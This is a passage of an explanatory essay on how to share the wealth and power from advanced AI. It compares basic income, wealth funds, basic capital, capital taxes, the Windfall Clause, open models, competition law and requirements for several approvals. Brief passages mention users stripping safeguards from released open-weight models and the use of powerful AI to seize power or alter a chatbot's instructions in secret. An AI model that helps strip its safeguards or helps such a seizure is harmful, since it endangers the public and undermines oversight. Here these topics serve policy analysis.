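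History gives some support to this doubt. According to 格隆, about 7,000 families held some 80% of the land in the British Isles in 1873, and the aristocracy's power collapsed after the First World War. If the owners of AI lost their power too, everyone else's share would depend on who replaced them. An elected government might share the wealth more widely, but a dictator who seized it would have both the wealth and the army, and buying shares now would not protect anyone.

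### A rich world with one ruler and a poorer one without

Most of these objections are about risk. A thought experiment can help separate that worry from a dislike of being ruled. In one imaginary world, everyone has $10 million a year and a single kind ruler makes all the important decisions. In another, everyone has $100,000 a year and people govern themselves through elections and courts.

Some people would accept less political power in exchange for more wealth. Millions of Indians, who can vote at home, have moved to work in the Gulf states, where they can't. Many of them evidently value the higher wages more than a vote.

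The logarithm seems to support their view, since it rises by 4.6 when income is multiplied by 100. But it also implies that moving from $100,000 to $10 million a year is worth slightly more than moving from $3 a day to $100,000 a year. That is hard to believe, because someone leaving $3 a day can newly afford food, medicine and school, whereas the extra millions buy luxuries such as a yacht. Drexler acknowledges this weakness in a footnote, writing that most people would be far more eager to double their present wealth than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. A gift that costs a rich giver little may therefore also do little for someone who is already comfortable, and so compensate her poorly for losing her say. If the self-governing world had only $3 a day for each person, far more people would reasonably choose the ruler.

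Bostrom and colleagues suggest comparing the two worlds on power alone. They think most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Both options give power over one life on average. Suppose a lottery among eight billion people chose the ruler of the first world. Each person would have one chance in eight billion of power over eight billion lives, which is again one life on average. Anyone who would turn down the smaller gamble should be even less willing to accept this one.

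A kind ruler might let people run their own lives, and that would satisfy anyone who doesn't much mind who decides everything else. But as Pettit would point out, the ruler could still change his mind. If courts and voters could stop him, he would no longer be the only ruler. No amount of money would satisfy anyone who shares Lovett's objection to being a subordinate at all.

If their rulers turn against them, the Indian workers in the Gulf can go home, a protection that nobody in the first world has.

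## Sharing income, sharing ownership and sharing control

Nearly everyone who lives in Alaska gets a yearly payment from the state's oil fund. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the payment, so each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, which meant that Alaskans owned the fund together but had no individual right to make it pay the full amount.

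Schemes for sharing the gains from AI also differ in what they share. A yearly payment spreads wealth and a free AI model spreads capability, but neither necessarily gives people any say over the people who run AI companies or protection from them.

### From gifts to kill switches

Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes by how much control each gives citizens over capital, which would earn nearly all income under full automation. Starting with the least control, they are:

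1. Philanthropy, in which the owners of machines choose to give money away.
2. Universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone regular cash.
3. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the government owns shares and spends the dividends on its citizens.
4. Universal basic capital, in which each citizen owns shares or other assets that earn an income.
5. Universal basic capital with "kill switches", in which citizens can also redirect, shut down or even destroy particular machines.

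People on a basic income can influence companies only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. If a company moves abroad, those politicians may no longer be able to tax or regulate it. A shareholder keeps the dividends and vote that come with the shares wherever the company moves, and so does a fund that owns shares on other people's behalf.

Alaska has a wealth fund that pays residents something like a small basic income. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that more people worked part time because of the payments but total employment did not fall, which is reassuring while the economy still needs workers.

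Norway spends its fund's money on public services instead. The fund is worth about $2 trillion, or some $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. This broad ownership has made Norwegians rich without giving them much control over any one company. In 2025 the fund voted against a pay package for Elon Musk at Tesla worth up to $1 trillion, but it owned only about 1% of the company, and the package passed with over 75% of the vote.

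Berggruen and Gardels argue in *Universal Basic Capital* for giving everyone an ownership stake in AI, since wages may no longer spread its gains. The United States has begun on a tiny scale with a 2025 law, under which the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The child normally can't withdraw the money before turning 18. At 5% a year, it would grow to about $2,400 by then. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* calls these accounts an embryonic form of universal basic capital.

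Trammell and Ho admit their order is not strict. A voter-controlled fund that uses its shareholder votes aggressively could give citizens more say than shares scattered among millions of people, because small investors often don't vote. Some shares also carry no votes, such as Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic.

Trammell and Ho compare the debate over whether governments should hand out income or shares to the one over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. Anyone who gets a basic income could use it to buy shares, so a government that hands out shares instead must think people would choose badly or that their choices affect others. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for handing out shares. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, much as the American founders thought widespread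 gun ownership would protect people from tyranny. And a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of individuals.

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike by letting people switch off machines as they once withdrew their labour. Trammell and Ho mention it mainly to show how far the idea of sharing control could go, and they warn of immense risks. If any one of a million citizens could shut down a power station, someone would soon do it and the city would lose power. If half of them had to agree, the switch would work more like a referendum, but a government with an obedient robot army could order the robots to disconnect the switches before anyone used them.

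### Taxing capital across borders

All these schemes except philanthropy need a government to take money or shares from somebody. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, whose rate rises with a person's wealth. They think almost nothing else could stop inequality from growing under full automation.

A flat tax on wealth would not stop the faster-growing fortunes from pulling ahead. If one fortune grows by 40% a year and another by 20%, taking the same percentage of both leaves the ratio between them growing just as fast. To keep that ratio constant, the government would have to take an extra seventh of the faster-growing fortune every year (1 − 1.2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.14).

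The cost is slower growth. Today long-run growth in rich countries comes mainly from better technology, so a tax that reduces saving makes a country somewhat poorer without permanently slowing it down. Once machines can build more machines without workers, growth depends directly on how much of their income people reinvest. If capital earns 50% a year and its owners reinvest 80% of what they receive, the economy grows by 40% a year. If the government takes a tenth of capital income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 36%:

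(50% − 5%) × 0.8 = 36%

After 20 years the economy would be about 470 times its original size instead of about 840 times. Few citizens would feel poor, but a government that feared a faster-growing rival might not accept the slower growth.

Trammell and Patel suggest that taxing large inheritances would do less to discourage saving. Around half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had kept in case they lived longer. The government could also add to small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

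Owners can also move their capital abroad, which is a harder problem. They can do this by building their next factory somewhere else, without shipping the old one. An investor might have equal amounts of capital in two countries when one of them raises its tax. If she reinvests all her returns in the other country and nothing wears out, she will have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax once her total has grown by half. That takes just over eight years at a return of 5% a year, and seven months at 100% a year.

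Automated factories would also be easier to move, since they wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. Some could operate at sea or in space, outside any country's borders. A tax haven today usually has too few people to become a great power, but a fully automated one could attract enough capital to outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel express what they call a tenuous hope that AI will help governments monitor each other and keep their promises.

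In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt companies based in the United States from its main rules. The United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies, had enough influence to get this exemption, which is a bad sign for a tax that would need its cooperation.

Owners can't move land and minerals to avoid a tax, and taxing them doesn't reduce their supply. But the tax can't raise more than the income they produce, which is only about 5% of world income. Bostrom and colleagues' calculation suggests that this could still be enough to end poverty in a very rich world, though the largest fortunes would keep growing.

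### The Windfall Clause

A company could instead promise to share its profits before it has them. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding commitment to give away part of any profits that amount to a substantial fraction of the world's output. Signing would earn a company goodwill and cost it little at first, because such profits are unlikely.

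For example, a company might agree to give away 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion today. If it made a profit of $2.2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, or about $24 for each person on Earth. It would owe much more if AI made the world economy much larger and the company's profit grew with it.

The clause would take effect just when its signatory had become one of the most powerful organisations in the world, so forcing it to pay could be difficult. The signatory could also avoid reporting profits by spending its revenue on more computers.

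OpenAI once had a similar rule. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above its caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025 the company replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26% of them. The nonprofit's stake is already valuable, whereas its old claim would have paid out only if profits were improbably large. But if OpenAI ever makes profits that large, most of them will now go to other shareholders.

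No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### American proposals for public stakes

In 2026 several AI companies and politicians proposed giving the American public a share of the industry. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. It describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy. Tech Policy Press complains that the mechanisms are vague.

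Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI might give the federal government 5% of the company and wanted other AI developers to do something similar. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in the main AI-related companies would be worth around $800 billion. If a fund of that size paid out 5% annually, each American would get about $120 a year.

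*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. The shares would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion at current prices, or some $20,000 for each American, and a 5% dividend would pay everyone just over $1,000 a year.

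Anthropic links its proposals to how badly AI affects jobs. For unemployment of around 5%, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends opening capital accounts like the children's ones to more people and allowing more kinds of investment in them. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Anthropic would support slowing AI development if people lost jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided that the same rules applied to every company. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has also suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Anthropic has committed $200 million of its own money to research on such policies rather than to payments to the public.

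By December 2026 Congress had not passed Sanders's bill, and no leading AI developer appeared to have handed over any shares. The children's accounts are law, but they were not designed to share the gains from AI.

### What a public stake would change

One objection to public shareholding is that it gives the government a reason to favour the companies it is supposed to regulate. In 2026 federal officials were deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and with a 5% stake the government would have made money by approving a release. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that the managers of a public fund would support sales of Nvidia's chips as eagerly as private investors do. It cites the Norwegian state's stakes in oil companies as a precedent.

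The federal government already takes 21% of company profits in tax, so it has a financial interest in AI even without owning shares. But a stake would also reward it for helping particular companies beat their rivals, whereas the tax applies to every profitable company. Norway's wealth fund largely avoids this problem by investing only abroad, in thousands of companies that Norway doesn't regulate. An American fund could also hold a broad mix of shares, but it would then gain less if AI companies did unusually well and have less influence over them.

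The public might also receive shares when their price is at its peak. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, adds that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. An AI company can lose its value if its best researchers leave or a rival overtakes it, whereas oil stays in the ground whoever owns it.

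Sanders's office replies that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but people who relied on the yearly payment would lose part of their income. AI companies also tend to spend their cash on growth, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay its dividend. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would have about 60% left after ten years (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and less voting power as a result.

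Sanders's plan would redistribute power as well as money. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought harmful and push for better ones. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half of a company's votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own proposals.

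The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects to how much power the seven commissioners would have. If they decided by majority, any four could block a decision at every large AI company in the country. Anyone who trusts elected politicians to choose better people than founders and investors would still consider this an improvement. But citizens could influence the commissioners only by voting for the president and Congress. A president who wanted to control AI would also find it easier to pressure one commission than a dozen companies.

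A non-voting public stake in AI companies would avoid creating a new centre of power, but it would leave the companies' present leaders in charge. Advocates of a public stake should therefore specify whether it is meant to raise money or to control companies, because the best design for one purpose can be a bad one for the other.

### Open models and public computers

A government can also give people direct access to AI. Open-weight models provide this access without any payment and give users some protection from a supplier's power, though they are some months behind the best closed models.

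In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models are enough. The best closed models may keep or extend their lead, and people need capital to profit from open ones.

Public computing is meant for people and institutions without that capital. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, recommends that governments invest in public computing and open models, and in training people to use them. It assesses each project by how open it is, who governs it and whether it serves public values, since a state-funded model isn't really public if only a ministry can inspect it.

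Two Swiss federal universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights along with the training methods and details of the data, so outsiders can check how they made it. Apertus was already well behind the frontier when it came out. That matters little to a researcher studying how models learn, but it is a serious handicap for a company whose competitors use the best models.

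Public computers can also give some people power over others, because somebody has to decide who may use them. If a minister controlled the only large computer that universities could afford, researchers might become reluctant to criticise her. Giving everyone a fixed allowance, like the "compute budget" that Sam Altman suggested, would leave officials with less discretion.

### Wide access and misuse

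Giving more people capable AI also gives more people the ability to do harm. If a million people have a model that could help someone start a deadly epidemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it that way, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. If only 1,000 people with the same odds have it, the chance is 0.1%. The odds are invented, but they show why people who trust nearly all their neighbours might still not want all of them to have such a model.

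Supporters of restrictions add that a mistaken release can't be undone. Once a developer has published the weights, users can remove the safeguards, as Fasano and colleagues showed with GLM-5.3. Someone can copy a model in minutes, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

Supporters of open models reply that a dangerous user may need a laboratory, materials and practical skill as well as advice, and that the police can look for those. Defenders benefit from open models too, and independent researchers can examine them for hidden flaws or loyalties. Restrictions also leave the most powerful models with the companies and governments that might misuse them on the largest scale. If ten organisations had such a model and each had an independent 1% chance of trying to seize power with it, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one would try.

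Whether access to AI should be open or restricted depends on what the AI can do. Tutors and translators should be open to everybody, because they can do little harm and would benefit many people. The case for restriction is much stronger for AI that can help make biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill millions and publishing a defence doesn't protect people immediately.

One model can do all these things, but developers can sometimes remove some abilities and keep the others. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models did about as well on other subjects, and they resisted substantial efforts to teach them the missing knowledge afterwards, but they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. The method would also be less useful against hacking,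 because a model that understands programming well enough to repair software already knows much of what it needs to attack it.

If developers can't separate the uses, they can delay publishing the weights while defenders prepare, or offer the risky functions only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Both methods give somebody the power to choose who gets access. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder to turn away a critic or a competitor and falsely claim safety as the reason.

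### Competition law

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers competition policy a critical tool for keeping market power from becoming political power. He worries that governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals will exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and that these companies will then absorb industries such as energy and logistics. A company that supplied AI to much of the world could cut off a whole country, with an effect equivalent to a national strike, or cut off a single business to punish it.

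Competition authorities can block mergers, break up companies or make them deal with rivals on fair terms. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled a lawsuit by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other American companies for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, especially by small and young companies. But they found no such increase in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out its competitors.

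If ten companies sell similar AI, none of them can do much harm to a country by cutting it off. Competition offers less protection against what the companies might do together, such as lobbying against a tax they all dislike.

Competition can also make safety harder to achieve. Companies afraid of losing customers may release models before testing them properly, and if they agree to wait, the agreement may look like an illegal cartel. Governments could allow such agreements under public supervision, as long as they cover testing and release but not prices.

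### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues want the people who produce information to bargain with AI companies as a group. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, even when producing it was expensive. An AI company can do without any one newspaper if a thousand others report the same events, so each newspaper has to accept whatever it is offered. If they all negotiate together, the company can't replace them so easily.

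Vincent and colleagues suggest that the producers negotiate not only over money but also over what companies may use the data for and what they must report. This would give journalists, researchers and ordinary users some control over AI. Producers who agree on terms together could themselves break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to say clearly which joint ventures are allowed.

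A lawsuit that authors brought as a group against Anthropic suggests both the promise and the limits of collective action. In 2025 the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Few of the authors could have afforded to sue alone. But the company was paying for having downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal. Where companies may legally use published data without permission, its producers can withhold little except what they haven't published yet.

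Like a strike, this kind of bargaining works only while the other side needs what is being withheld. If AI systems start to learn mostly from their own experiments, human writers may lose this leverage too, though up-to-date news and private records could remain valuable for longer.

### Requiring several approvals

The measures above mostly limit power by giving other people money or AI of their own. Another approach is to stop anyone from using the most powerful AI alone. Laws or company rules could require several independent parties to approve a few consequential actions, such as changing whom a military AI obeys or secretly altering the instructions of a chatbot that millions of people use.

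Imagine three officials who each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving an illegal order and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legal one. If they make their decisions independently, the rule they follow matters a great deal:

| Approvals needed | Illegal order goes ahead | Legal order goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One named official | 10% | 90% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

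Requiring two of the three officials to approve an order protects better against abuse than relying on one official, and it blocks fewer legal orders. Requiring all three is much safer against abuse but blocks more than a quarter of legal orders, which could be disastrous during an attack. A unanimity rule is therefore better suited to actions that can wait, such as giving a new model control of weapons, than to emergencies.

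The calculation depends on the officials being independent. If one president appoints all three and can dismiss them, their approvals may give little more protection than one. The rule also has to cover the person at the top. In the United States, more than one officer must act to launch a nuclear missile, which protects the country from a rogue officer, but the president alone can order the launch.

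The parties must also understand what they are approving. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) recommends sharing the most advanced AI capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. A court or a parliament with its own AI could check a ministry's claims. Sharing AI with such institutions spreads control with less risk of misuse than publishing the model's weights, which would make it available to everyone. Ordinary people would still depend on those institutions to represent them.

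The table compares the proposals by what each would spread if it worked:

| Proposal | Wealth | Capability | Power over others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | As donors choose | As donors choose | Stays with donors | Donors can stop |
| Basic income | Yes | Indirectly | Makes employers easier to refuse | Governments can cut it |
| Public wealth fund | Yes | Indirectly | Moves some to officials | Regulators profit from what they regulate |
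| Basic capital | Yes | Indirectly | Spreads some if shares carry votes | People may sell, and small holdings rarely decide |
| Kill switches | Protect it | No | Spread widely | A few people could do great damage |
| Progressive capital tax | Yes | Indirectly | Shrinks the largest fortunes | Capital can move abroad |
| Windfall Clause | Only after huge profits | Indirectly | Stays with the company | Hard to enforce |
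| Open-weight models | Through cheaper AI | Yes | Weakens suppliers | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Public computing | A little | Yes | Moves some to officials | Officials decide who gets access |
| Competition law | Through lower prices | Yes | Divides it among companies | Can encourage unsafe haste |
| Bargaining over data | To producers | No | Gives producers some | Fails if AI stops needing their data |
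| Several approvals | No | No | Limits what one person can do | Approvers may collude or cause deadlock |
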